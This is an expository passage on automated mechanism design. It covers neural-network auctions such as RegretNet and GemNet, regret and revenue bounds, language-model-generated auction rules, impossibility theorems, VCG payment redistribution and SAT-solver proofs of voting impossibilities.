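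Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent derived the best menu for one buyer and two items with values between 0 and 1. Each item costs 2/3 and the pair costs (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862.

| Entry | Price | Gain with values 0.9 and 0.1 | Gain with values 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 | 0.667 | 0.233 | −0.067 |
| Item 2 | 0.667 | −0.567 | −0.167 |
| Both | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.238 |

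The first buyer takes item 1 and the second takes both. Revenue averages 0.549, compared with 0.5 when the items are sold separately at their best prices.

When a buyer reports her values truthfully, the software picks the menu entry that gives her the highest utility. A false report could only make it pick a different entry, which would give her no more. This argument works for any menu, so the rule is strategyproof throughout training. Restricting the rule to menus also loses nothing. Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that under any truthful rule for one buyer, utility is a convex function of the buyer's values, and a maximum over enough menu entries can approximate every such function.

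During training, the program spreads each simulated buyer's choice over several entries, with most of the weight on the best one. If buyers simply took their best entry, the program would account for the extra revenue from a slightly higher price but not for the buyers it drives away, and it would keep raising prices. The finished rule uses the exact choice.

### Several bidders without regret

Affine maximisers, the weighted versions of VCG from the last section, are strategyproof for any number of bidders, so a program can train their weights and bonuses in the same way. Curry and colleagues (2022) also let the program adjust the list of possible allocations, including lotteries. They started with up to 4,096 random allocations. After training on the two-bidder, two-item problem, the auction used only seven to ten of them, none of which was a lottery. In a problem they built to favour lotteries,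 with two bidders who each want one of four items, average revenue was 2.06 with lotteries and 0.84 without.

The long list of allocations seems to help mainly by supplying many random starting points. Retraining only the surviving allocations from their original starting values gave revenue of 0.870, compared with 0.772 for the same number of new random allocations.

AMenuNet, which Zhijian Duan and colleagues published in 2023, uses a neural network to generate the allocations, weights and bonuses. It is still limited to affine maximisers, which sometimes affects who gets an item. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) examines an auction of three items in which two of the three bidders value every item at 0.2. AMenuNet sometimes gave the second item there to the remaining bidder even when she valued it at zero.

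GemNet goes beyond affine maximisers by giving every bidder a menu. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that any strategyproof rule can be written as a set of menus, one per bidder, each depending only on the other bidders' bids. In Vickrey's auction, for example, each bidder's menu offers the item at the highest rival bid. At these prices, ties aside, only one bidder wants it. But menus produced by a trained network may lead two bidders to choose the same item.

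Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bidders called Squirrel and Panda. Squirrel chooses an acorn from its menu. Panda values the acorn at 2 and the other item at 6. If Panda's menu offers the other item for 4 and the pair for 5, Panda gains 2 by buying that item alone and 3 by buying the pair. It chooses the pair, so the auction sells the acorn twice.

GemNet raises prices so that Panda and Squirrel don't both choose the acorn. If the pair costs 6.5, Panda gains only 1.5 from it and chooses the single item. Removing the acorn from Panda's menu whenever Squirrel wants it would not work, because Squirrel's menu depends on Panda's bid. Panda could bid in a way that makes the acorn unattractive to Squirrel and then get it.

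The program makes these corrections after training, in several steps:

1. It fixes one possible bid by Squirrel, which also fixes Panda's menu.
2. It goes through a grid of values that Panda might have. For each, it works out what Squirrel would choose and marks the entries on Panda's menu that clash with that choice.
3. It solves an integer program for the smallest price changes that make some compatible entry better than every clashing one, at every point of the grid.
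4. It repeats this for other bids by Squirrel, and then corrects Squirrel's menus in the same way, taking Panda's corrected menus as given.

A solution always exists because, in the worst case, the program can make every entry too expensive to buy. To cover values between the grid points, the program requires the compatible entry to win by a safety margin, calculated from how fast the network's prices can change. The corrections to a bidder's menu never depend on that bidder's own bid, so the auction remains strategyproof. Training also penalises clashes, so few remain and the program can skip most of the work. For the two-bidder, two-item problem, this cut the average number of yes-or-no variables in an integer program from 548,866 to 28.

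Wang and colleagues tested auctions with up to eight bidders and up to ten items. GemNet earned more than the affine maximisers in every setting and slightly less than RegretNet, which has an advantage because it is not strategyproof.

### How close to the best possible?

The table follows the two-bidder, two-item problem over time. ALGNet is a 2021 successor to RegretNet with a simpler training method.

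| Year | Rule | Average revenue | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Bundling bonus and minimum prices | 0.871 | 0 |
| 2017–2019 | RegretNet | 0.878 | below 0.001 |
| 2021 | ALGNet | 0.879 | 0.0006 |
| 2022 | Affine maximiser with lotteries | 0.868 | 0 |
| 2024 | GemNet | 0.876 | 0 |
| 2026 | Upper limit for any strategyproof rule | 0.892 | |

On this problem, seven years of work with neural networks raised the revenue of exactly strategyproof rules to about half a per cent above that of a formula with three numbers. The last row shows the advance since then. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) uses a neural network to prove an upper bound on the revenue of any auction.

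For example, suppose one buyer values a single item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the low and high types' chances of getting the item, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ their payments. Revenue is ½*p*₁ + ½*p*₂. The high type must not gain by posing as the low type, so 2*q*₂ − *p*₂ ≥ 2*q*₁ − *p*₁. Multiplying this by ½ and rearranging gives ½*p*₂ ≤ *q*₂ − *q*₁ + ½*p*₁, so revenue is at most *q*₂ − *q*₁ + *p*₁. The low type must not lose by taking part, so *p*₁ ≤ *q*₁, and revenue is at most *q*₂. Since *q*₂ is a probability, no rule can earn more than 1. Selling at a price of 1 earns 1, so it is optimal.

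This proof consists of two multipliers, ½ for the first constraint and 1 for the second, chosen so that the payments cancel. A larger auction needs a multiplier for every possible lie. Jiang and colleagues train a network to choose them, and build it so that the payments cancel whatever its adjustable numbers are. A badly trained network therefore gives a limit that is higher than necessary but still valid. The program works on a grid of values and then corrects for the rounding, so the limit also holds for the original problem, where values vary continuously.

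The limit was 0.944 with 10 values per item, 0.912 with 25 and 0.892 with 50. GemNet's auction is therefore within 1.8 per cent of the optimum, and probably closer, because the limit was still falling as the grid became finer. For one buyer and two items, where the true optimum is 0.549, the same method with 50 values per item gave 0.558, which is 1.6 per cent too high. For three bidders and two items, the limit is 1.120 and GemNet earns 1.079.

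Jiang and colleagues also list a RegretNet revenue of 0.908. That is above the limit, so no strategyproof auction can match it, and part of it comes from letting bidders gain by lying. The 0.878 in the table, which Curry and colleagues cite, is below the limit. RegretNet runs may differ this much because their settings allow different amounts of regret.

### From a trained network to a theorem

A network outputs a table of prices or a picture of who wins at which valuations, for one particular setting. Researchers can sometimes guess the exact rule behind it and then prove by duality, as in the example with two multipliers, that no rule earns more. They have used both RochetNet and MenuNet to find previously unknown optimal rules for a single buyer this way.

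Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, used the approach for a buyer who wants only one of several items. They trained networks on cases with two and three items, guessed the pattern, and proved it for any number. In one of their theorems, the chance that the buyer values item *j* below *x* is *x* to the power αⱼ, for *x* between 0 and 1. The seller should then ask the same price for every item:

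(*A* + 1)^(−1/*A*), where *A* is the sum of the αⱼ

The formula is easy to derive once a single price is known to be best. The buyer refuses a price *p* only if all her values are below it, which has probability *p*^*A*. Expected revenue is therefore *p*(1 − *p*^*A*), which is largest at the price above. For two items with evenly spread values, the price is 0.577 and expected revenue is 0.385. The hard part was to show that no collection of different prices and lotteries does better. It is surprising that a single price is best even when the items differ. If α is 1 for one item and 3 for the other, the buyer's average values are 0.5 and 0.75, yet the seller should ask 0.669 for either.

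Their other theorem covers values spread evenly between *c* and *c* + 1. Charging the same price for every item is optimal exactly when *c* is at or below a threshold. At the threshold, the best such price *p* for *n* items satisfies (*n* + 1)(*c* + 1 − *p*) = *c* + 1. Combined with the condition for the best price, this equation gives a threshold of 1 for two items and about 1.31 for three. Above it, the seller can earn more with a more elaborate menu.

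Curry, Fan and Parkes (2024), in *Optimal Automated Market Makers*, applied RochetNet to a trader who stands ready to buy and sell. Such market makers usually set a buying and a selling price for each good separately. The trained menus also offered discounts for combined trades, and the researchers proved one family of them optimal. In one example, a customer can buy a good for 5/6 or sell one for 1/6. Buying one good and selling the other would cost 0.67 as separate trades but costs about 0.43 as a combined trade. Such discounts raised the market maker's profit by up to 11.4 per cent.

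These theorems all concern a single buyer or customer, and networks have contributed less to exact results for several bidders. GemNet recovers the only optimal auction of this kind that theorists had already worked out, which is Andrew Yao's auction for two items that each bidder values at one of two amounts. Okada and Mikami's theorem from the last section did not start from a network, and its 1/3 penalty for splitting the items goes back to a 2007 paper in which Philippe Jehiel and colleagues optimised a small family of auctions.

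### What a small average regret can hide

A regret below 0.001 is small when values run up to 1, but it is an average. Average regret would be 0.001 if every bidder could gain 0.001 by misreporting, or if one bidder in 200 could gain 0.2 and the rest nothing. The second case is much worse for a seller whose bidders use software to look for such opportunities.

Measured regret may also be too low. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that a numerical search for the best lie can only underestimate regret, because it may miss a better one. Dütting and colleagues proved that, with enough simulated bids, low regret in training means low regret on new bids, but their theorem applies to average regret and assumes the best lie for each set of bids is known.

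In 2020, Michael Curry, Ping-yeh Chiang, Tom Goldstein and John Dickerson showed how to find a bidder's most profitable false report with certainty. They modified RegretNet so that each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. An integer program can then represent the network exactly, with one yes-or-no variable per unit, and solve for the best false report. Each solution certifies the network for only one set of true values, so checking several sets leaves the values between them uncertified. Kong and colleagues also note that formal verification is hard to scale to larger networks.

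The regret also makes RegretNet's revenue hard to interpret, because that revenue is calculated assuming honest bids. Jiang and colleagues report that RegretNet earned 12.805 on one version of Yao's problem, where the optimum is 12.740, with a regret of about 0.01. On another version, it earned 6.680 against an optimum of 6.722, with nearly the same regret, so it was neither optimal nor strategyproof.

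None of this matters much if a researcher uses the network to generate conjectures, since a proof will settle them. A seller who wants to run the auction has better options, such as GemNet for several items. For bidders whose values are correlated, as when rival companies estimate the oil under the same field, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) describes a strategyproof method whose revenue is on average 0.26 per cent below an upper limit. A strategyproof version of RegretNet falls short by 2.7 per cent.

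### Can anyone read the rule?

Curry and colleagues objected in 2022 that the only way to explain a RegretNet auction to bidders is to give them the network's parameters. Menus and affine maximisers are easier to explain. An affine maximiser with ten allocations fits on a page, and GemNet's auctions have clearer boundaries than RegretNet's between the values at which a bidder wins an item and those at which she does not.

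Kong and colleagues tried to interpret CITransNet, an existing successor to RegretNet that also uses public information about the bidders and items. They trained it for two bidders and five items. Inside the network, 64 numbers represent each pair of a bidder and an item. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of at most 32 features from a dictionary of 512. Replacing the original numbers with the rewritten ones hardly changed the auction's results.

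A language model then wrote a description of when each feature is active, and the researchers tested whether a model that saw only the description could predict this for new auctions. When it predicted that a feature would be active, it was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Some descriptions were good and others were wrong. Changing a feature's strength was more informative. For 165 of the 512 features, this steadily moved an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's utility in the direction the researchers had predicted. Strengthening 26 of these features significantly raised the measured regret, and strengthening 17 lowered it.

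In a separate network for single-item auctions, one feature stayed almost inactive exactly when Myerson's optimal auction would leave the item unsold, although the network had not been given Myerson's rule. This kind of analysis could help an engineer find out why an auction failed to sell anything, or which part of it encourages bidders to lie, but it does not give bidders a reason to believe that bidding honestly is in their interest.

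### Letting a language model write the rule

Familiar auctions are easy to understand because people can state their rules in a line or two. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) aimed for similar readability by having a language model write auctions as short computer programs. They used FunSearch, which keeps a pool of programs, asks the model to improve on the good ones, and scores the results.

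In a single-item auction, the model writes only the function that decides who wins. The researchers wrote the other two parts of the code, a rule that corrects any such function to make it strategyproof and a simulation that estimates average revenue.

Suppose the model writes a function under which, given the rivals' bids, bidder 1 wins if she bids between 3 and 5 or more than 8. This rewards lying, because a bidder who values the item at 7 would bid 4. The fixing rule raises the threshold to the point above which she always wins, so she now wins only if she bids more than 8, and she pays 8. The auction becomes strategyproof but loses the sales to her at bids between 3 and 5. Functions are scored after this repair, so the search favours those that need little repair.

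The method rediscovered several known rules, including auctions with a minimum price and, in special cases, Myerson's optimal auction. Myerson's rule converts each bid into a "virtual value" and sells to the bidder with the highest one, if it is not negative. For a bidder whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *h*, the virtual value is twice the bid minus *h*. If *h* is 1 for bidder 1 and 2 for bidder 2, bids of 0.8 and 1.2 give virtual values of 0.6 and 0.4. Bidder 1 wins despite the lower bid and pays 0.7, the lowest bid that would still have won.

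Liu and colleagues also applied the method to VCG auctions that return most of the payments to the bidders, which is useful when a group shares out something it owns, with no seller. To keep bidders honest, each refund may depend only on the others' bids. With three bidders, the rule could refund to each a third of the lower of the other two bids. If the bids are 10, 8 and 6, the winner pays 8 and the refunds are 2, 2 and 2.67, so only 1.33 leaves the group. Here too the search found a rule that researchers had already designed by hand.

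The model can also translate a neural auction into code. The researchers showed it examples of bids and RegretNet's results for them, and it wrote programs that imitate those results. The programs gave some insight into what the network does.

Rediscovering Myerson's auction is weaker evidence than discovering a new one, since it is in standard textbooks and the language model was presumably trained on some of them. The fixing rule also limits where the method applies. In all of these tests, a bidder's type is a single number, and an allocation rule can be made strategyproof as long as a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser. With several items, the rule must meet a stricter condition, which Curry and colleagues describe in their survey as cyclic monotonicity. If possible types were arranged in a ring and each were given the previous type's allocation, the total value must never rise.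 Repairing an arbitrary program to meet that condition for several bidders at once, without selling any item twice, is much harder than raising one threshold.

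## Can a rule made for one setting avoid the impossibility theorems?

Sandholm argued in 2003 that automated design can get around the impossibility theorems of economics, because it does not matter if a rule made for one setting would fail elsewhere. Conitzer makes the same argument in his dissertation and adds that when no rule can fully avoid a theorem, the search still finds the one that "minimizes the pain entailed by the impossibility".

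Every impossibility theorem assumes something about the preferences people may have. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for example, assumes that voters may hold any ranking, so the median rule can avoid it when preferences are single-peaked. A custom rule can therefore succeed only if its setting violates one of the theorem's assumptions. This is easy in some settings and impossible in others.

### A bridge for two

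In Conitzer's example, two people, here called Ada and Bo, may build a bridge that costs 6. They must pay for it themselves, and neither may pay more than they say it is worth to them. Ada values the bridge at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 10 with probability 0.6. Bo values it at 2 with probability 0.6 and at 11 with probability 0.4. The bridge is worth building unless both values are low.

Each would like to report a low value and let the other pay. Conitzer proves that no rule handles every problem of this kind perfectly, even if honesty only has to be best on average. A perfect rule would build exactly when the total value exceeds the cost, collect exactly the cost, and leave nobody worse off on average for taking part. For Ada and Bo, the solver found these two rules:

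| Ada's value | Bo's value | Probability | Strategyproof: chance of building | Strategyproof: Ada pays, Bo pays | Bayes-Nash: chance of building | Bayes-Nash: Ada pays, Bo pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 | 4, 2 | 1 | 4, 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.16 | 2/3 | 0.67, 3.33 | 1 | 0, 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.24 | 1 | 4, 2 | 1 | 0.67, 5.33 |

The payments in the third row of the strategyproof rule are averages. If the lottery selects the bridge, Ada pays 1 and Bo pays 5.

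The strategyproof rule cannot build more often in that row, because Ada would then gain by lying when both have high values. When both values are high, Bo could report 2 and still get the bridge for at most 2, so the rule cannot charge him more than that. Ada must then pay at least 4, which leaves her a gain of at most 6. If she reported 1 instead, she would pay at most 1 for a bridge worth 10 to her, a gain of at least 9 whenever the rule builds it. If the rule builds it with probability *q*, lying gains her at least 9*q* on average. Honesty is best only if 9*q* ≤ 6, so *q* can be at most 2/3. The average gain from the project is 6.40, compared with 6.72 if the bridge were built whenever it was worth building.

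The Bayes-Nash rule reaches 6.72 and collects exactly 6 each time, so it achieves in this setting what no rule can achieve in general. Under the solver's payments, Bo is indifferent between honesty and lying when his value is high, because both earn him 5.4 on average. The rule can avoid the impossibility without this tie. If Ada and Bo instead pay 3 each when both have high values, Bo earns 6.8 by being honest and 5.4 by lying, while Ada earns 6.4 by being honest and 4 by lying.

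### When the probabilities close the way out

A small change to the problem makes the impossibility apply again. Suppose the bridge still costs 6, but Ada and Bo each value it at 8 with probability *p* and at 0 otherwise. A person who values it at 0 will not pay. If only one of them wants the bridge, that person pays 6 and gains 2. If both want it, they gain 10 between them.

If both people are honest, the gains each expects when he or she has the high value add up to 4(1 − *p*) + 10*p*. A person who lies gets a free bridge worth 8 whenever the other wants it, so the two expected gains from lying add up to 16*p*. Honesty can be best for both only if *p* is at most 0.4. At *p* = 0.5, the honest total is 7 and the total from lying is 8, and no division of the cost can make up the difference. The best rule then builds the bridge with probability 5/6 when only one of them wants it. The search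 cannot remove the impossibility here, but it does measure the loss, which is a drop in the average gain from 3.50 to 3.33.

For trade between a buyer and a seller, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a stronger result in 1983. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states it for two independent values, each of which can fall anywhere in some interval, where the intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no rule can be individually rational and Bayes-Nash incentive compatible, balance the budget, and always produce trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This holds for every pair of distributions that meets the conditions, so even a designer who knows the probabilities exactly cannot find such a rule by searching.

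The escape is to avoid the intervals. If the seller's value is certainly below 4 and the buyer's certainly above 4, a fixed price of 4 always works. A short list of possible values can work too, even if the ranges overlap. Suppose the seller values the item at 0 or 4 and the buyer at 3 or 7, all equally likely. They should trade unless the values are 4 and 3. This set of prices does it:

- 2 if the values are 0 and 3
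- 3.50 if they are 0 and 7
- 5 if they are 4 and 7

A buyer with value 7 expects to gain 2.75 by being honest and 2.50 by claiming a value of 3, and the same numbers hold for a seller with value 0. But if the seller's value can be anything between 0 and 4 and the buyer's anything between 3 and 7, the theorem applies and no prices work. A solver that replaces these intervals with a coarse grid may therefore find prices that work, even though none do once the grid is fine enough. Prices that depend on gaps between the possible values are only as reliable as the designer's reasons for believing that the values in those gaps cannot occur.

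In some cases, researchers know exactly how much a designer needs to know to avoid an impossibility. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) considers a group that can keep the status quo or replace it with another option, where people may attach any value to each option. No strategyproof rule can always pick the best option, leave nobody worse off than under the status quo, and need no outside money. Nakamura finds that the designer can overcome this by learning only bounds on the total gain under people's actual preferences. For two people, the designer needs to know some number *r* such that the total gain is either zero or between *r*/2 and *r*.

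Suppose two neighbours have a boundary dispute, and a surveyor can say that the best settlement would gain them between 50 and 100 in total. The rule gives each neighbour the total gain minus 50. Since each wants that total to be as large as possible, both report honestly, as under VCG. If the total gain is 80, each gets 30 and the remaining 20 goes to neither of them. If it is 100, each gets 50. The surveyor's bounds cannot be any wider, because with a gain of 120 the rule would have to pay out 140, and with a gain of 40 both neighbours would lose 10. For *n* people, the lower bound must be at least (*n* − 1)/*n* of the upper one, so larger groups need tighter bounds.

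Nakamura proves that if the money must also balance exactly, the designer has to know the exact total gain. This is a strong requirement when people's preferences are supposed to be private, and it suggests that exact budget balance is the harder of the two demands to meet.

### Giving the VCG payments back

Often there is no surveyor, and the group has to accept some loss. For example, partners dissolving a company may want the one who values it most to take it over. A second-price auction selects that partner, but there is no seller to keep the payment. Splitting the payment equally among the partners would give the second-highest bidder a reason to bid higher, because that bid sets the payment.

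The last section described a refund that avoids this for three bidders. With *n* bidders, each gets 1/*n* of the second-highest bid among the others. In the worst case, when only two people bid more than zero, these refunds return all but 2/*n* of the payment.

In *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, Guo and Conitzer (2009) looked for a better refund rule. They made each bidder's refund a weighted sum of the other bids, sorted from high to low, and used a computer to search for the weights that return the largest share of the payment in the worst case.

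With four bidders and one item, only two weights matter: *c* on the second-highest of the other bids and *d* on the third-highest. The highest must have no weight. Otherwise, if one person bid 10 and everyone else 0, the auction would collect nothing and still owe refunds. Call the bids *a*₁ ≥ *a*₂ ≥ *a*₃ ≥ *a*₄. The refunds add up to

2*c* · *a*₂ + (2*c* + *d*) · *a*₃ + 3*d* · *a*₄

This total must never exceed the payment *a*₂ and should always be at least *k* · *a*₂, with the share *k* as large as possible. Only three of the infinitely many combinations of bids need checking. Any sorted list (*a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄) is a sum of nonnegative multiples of (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so a linear condition that holds for these three holds for all.

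| *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄ | Total refund | Condition | With *c* = 2/7 and *d* = −1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2*c* | between *k* and 1 | 4/7 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4*c* + *d* | between *k* and 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4*c* + 4*d* | between *k* and 1 | 4/7 |

Refunds must also never be negative, which requires *c* ≥ 0 and *c* + *d* ≥ 0. The result is a small linear program, and its solution is in the last column. No other weights can do better, because the middle total, 4*c* + *d*, is one and a half times the first total plus a quarter of the third, so it is at least 1.75*k*. Since it cannot exceed 1, *k* is at most 4/7.

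Solving such programs for different group sizes shows a pattern, and the pattern turns out to have a simple formula. With *n* bidders and one item, the share that the best rule fails to return in the worst case is

(*n* − 1) / (2^(*n*−1) − 1)

Moulin (2007) independently derived the same rule mathematically in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*. The next table compares this rule with the simple refund. The figures for five or more bidders match those for the computed solutions in Guo's (2009) lecture on the joint work.

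| Bidders | Share returned in the worst case, simple refund | Share returned in the worst case, best refund |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% |
| 6 | 67% | 84% |
| 8 | 75% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 90% | 99.996% |

Some money must still leave the group, as Green and Laffont's theorem requires, but with ten people it is less than 2% of the payment. Guo and Conitzer also proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule, however complicated its formula, can return a larger share in the worst case if it treats bidders alike, always gives the item to the highest bidder and needs no outside money. The method suits only closed groups, because if anyone could join the auction, people with no interest in the item would turn up for the refund. It also fails when bidders may value a second unit more than the first, because then no refund scheme can guarantee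 to return any money.

Moulin measures the loss as a share of the total value of the items to the people who should get them, rather than as a share of the payments. He argues that payments say little about what is at stake, since they may be tiny compared with that value. With one item both measures lead to the same rule, but his measure shows how the loss depends on the other demands when there are several identical items and each person wants one. These are the worst-case losses for ten people:

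| Items | Nobody may lose by taking part | Losses allowed | One person gets an item and the auction's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 49% | 29% | 20% |
| 9 | 100% | 0.35% | 11% |

With nine items for ten people, requiring individual rationality causes a very large loss, while dropping the requirement leaves almost none. The last column shows a crude rule that Moulin credits to Jason Hartline. It gives an item to one person chosen in advance, auctions the others among the remaining nine people, and gives that person the revenue. Payments always balance and nobody loses by taking part, but the chosen person may not want the item. With five items, this rule still does best of the three. Allocating items less efficiently can therefore be worthwhile if the rule then wastes less money.

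### Balancing the books exactly

Hartline's rule raises the question of how to find the best rule that balances the budget in every case. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a computer can find such a rule quickly for a given list of types. The rule must be strategyproof and leave nobody worse off in any case. It must also avoid lotteries, which Conitzer says people would not accept in many real applications.

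Earlier results had settled the related problems in which the rule can use lotteries, cannot use payments, or can let a seller keep the money. Conitzer wrote this one down in 2015 for a research programme in Berkeley, and neither he nor the people he showed it to had solved it since.

Conitzer recounts in *More on AI and math* that he gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in 2026. The model failed to download his file and spent a long time on a guessed version of the problem, which he had already solved in an early paper. Given the right problem, it found various cases in which lotteries do better than any deterministic rule. Conitzer thought a competent doctoral student might manage about as much in a week, but the results did not settle the problem.

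Conitzer's colleague Ryan O'Donnell, who does not work in this area, then tried the same model and suggested that it first try to prove NP-hardness. The model succeeded on the first try, after nearly an hour. Conitzer writes in *Even more on AI and math* that the proof was more than seven pages long and that he could not see the intuition behind it. Once he knew the problem was NP-hard, he found his own two-page proof, which shows slightly more.

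The main version of the problem is NP-hard, although an integer program can still solve small cases. Several variants were still open when Conitzer wrote, including one where honesty only has to be best on average and one where the group may burn money, which lowers its welfare.

### Without payments

When money cannot change hands, a designer has fewer ways to reward honesty. Placing public facilities along a road is one of the easier cases. With one facility, the median rule and related rules are strategyproof. With two, a simple family of rules places the facilities at fixed positions in the sorted list of reported locations, such as the second and fourth of five. A resident can move a facility only by reporting a location on its far side, which pushes it further away from her, so nobody gains by lying.

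Theorists have mostly judged these rules by their worst case. Dimitris Fotakis and Christos Tzamos studied strategyproof rules that use no lotteries, treat residents alike, and keep the total distance within a fixed multiple of the optimum. They proved that with two facilities and at least five residents, the only such rule is to build at the two outermost locations, and that no such rule exists for three or more facilities.

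These results matter much less if the designer knows roughly where people live. Suppose five residents live at points chosen independently and uniformly at random along a road of length 1. Building two facilities at the homes of the outermost residents gives an average total walking distance of 0.50, while building at the homes of the second and fourth gives 0.42. The second rule has no worst-case guarantee. If one resident lives at 0 and the other four at 1, it puts both facilities at 1, although a facility at each end would reduce the total distance to zero. Such an arrangement is very unlikely when locations are uniformly random.

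Noah Golowich, Harikrishna Narasimhan and David Parkes (2018) trained neural networks to choose such rules for given distributions of residents. One kind of network can represent only strategyproof rules, which generalise the median to several facilities. Another adapts RegretNet and so is only nearly strategyproof. The learned rules matched or beat the best fixed positions and the best dictatorial rules. Most of the gain comes from measuring average rather than worst-case performance, so it reflects a different question as much as an escape from the theorem.

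Matching doctors with hospitals is harder. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Suppose Ana prefers North Hospital and Ben prefers South, while North prefers Ben and South prefers Ana. Two matchings are stable. The first gives both doctors their favourite hospital, and the second gives both hospitals their favourite doctor. If the rule picks the first, North can claim it would rather leave its post empty than hire Ana, which makes the second the only stable matching. If the rule picks the second, Ana can get North by claiming she would rather have no job than work at South. If the rule tosses a coin, North and Ana both have a reason to lie. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable matching rule is strategyproof for everybody.

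A designer can still ask how much stability a matching rule must give up to reduce the gains from lying. Sai Srivatsa Ravindranath and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to output random matchings, penalizing both instability and gains from lying, and varied the weights on the two penalties to find a range of compromises between the two goals. These compromises were substantially better than any lottery between known rules such as deferred acceptance, which is stable but strategyproof for only one side, and random serial dictatorship, in which participants choose partners in a random order and nobody gains by lying. The results come from small simulated markets, though, and don't provide a formula that a hospital association could adopt.

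Timo Mennle and Sven Seuken derived the shape of such frontiers for rules that turn rankings into lotteries. They measure a rule's manipulability by the most any voter can gain by lying, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. A rule's deficit is how far it falls short of another goal, such as electing the candidate with the most first places. Suppose an official uses plurality with probability 0.1 and otherwise elects the top choice on a randomly drawn ballot. Voters cannot gain by lying under the random ballot, so lying gains them at most a tenth of what it could under plurality. The deficit is at most nine tenths of the random ballot's, because plurality has none.

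Mixtures like this put an upper limit on the frontier, but another rule may do better than any of them. Mennle and Seuken proved that the whole frontier consists of finitely many optimal rules and mixtures of neighbouring ones, and that linear programs can find the optimal rules. They computed the frontier for three alternatives and up to 18 voters.

In 2007, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed incremental mechanism design, which starts from a simple rule that people can manipulate. A program looks for profiles at which somebody gains by lying and changes the outcome there, for example to the one the lie would have produced, so that person no longer needs to lie. It then repeats the search on the new rule. From suitable starting points, versions of this procedure produce the VCG mechanism and plurality with a runoff.

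An election with 100 voters shows how a rule can be repaired and why it may need further repair. Suppose 45 voters rank *a-b-c*, 28 rank *b-a-c* and 27 rank *c-b-a*. Under plurality, *a* wins with 45 votes, and the supporters of *c* would do better to vote for *b*. The repaired rule therefore elects *b* when everybody votes honestly, as does a runoff between *a* and *b*. But supporters of *a* can manipulate the runoff. If two of them rank *c* first, *c* reaches the runoff instead of *b*, with 29 votes to 28, and *a* then beats *c* by 71 to 29.

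In an election where voters may hold any ranking, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem means that the repairs can never produce a useful strategyproof rule. Better statistics about the voters do not help, because strategyproofness has to hold at every profile, however unlikely. Sandholm's claim therefore fails in this case, and a longer search or a larger network would not help.

Requiring only that honesty be best on average helps less in voting than it did with the bridge. Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen studied voting rules under which an honest ranking is best on average for every set of utilities that fits the ranking. In 2004 they proved that many reasonable rules meet this condition if all rankings are equally likely and voters' preferences are independent. For almost any other independent probabilities, only dictatorships meet it when at least three alternatives can win.

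## How do computers prove that no voting rule meets a set of demands?

A computer could prove an impossibility theorem by checking every possible voting rule and finding that none meets a list of axioms, but there are too many rules to check one by one. A theorem such as Arrow's covers any number of voters and alternatives, so it covers infinitely many rules. Even with two voters and three alternatives, the voters can rank the alternatives in 36 combinations, and a social welfare function assigns one of six rankings to each combination, so there are 6³⁶ such functions, or about 10²⁸.

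Tang and Lin overcame both obstacles in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (2009). They proved by hand that if some rule met Arrow's conditions for many voters and alternatives, then some rule would also meet them for two voters and three alternatives. They then gave the small case to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. It showed in less than a second that no such rule exists. General-purpose theorem provers have done worse. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that Grandi and Endriss tried to use one to find a proof of Arrow's theorem but failed outside minimal cases.

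### The smallest case as a formula

Endriss (2024), in *Computational Social Choice 2024*, works through the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for two voters and three alternatives. The formula has one variable for each pair of profile and alternative, for example "*a* wins when voter 1 reports *a-b-c* and voter 2 reports *c-b-a*". There are 36 profiles, so the formula has 108 variables. The demands on the rule become clauses, which are lists of statements where at least one must hold.

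| Demand | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wins | At each profile, *a* wins or *b* wins or *c* wins | 36 |
| Only one alternative wins | At each profile, for each pair, one of the two loses | 108 |
| Strategyproofness | For each voter, profile, alternative ballot and pair, the one the voter likes less loses under the honest ballot, or the one the voter likes more loses under the other ballot | 1,296 |
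| Every alternative can win | For each alternative, it wins at profile 1, or at profile 2, and so on up to 36 | 3 |
| No dictator | For each voter, his or her favourite loses at profile 1, or at profile 2, and so on | 2 |

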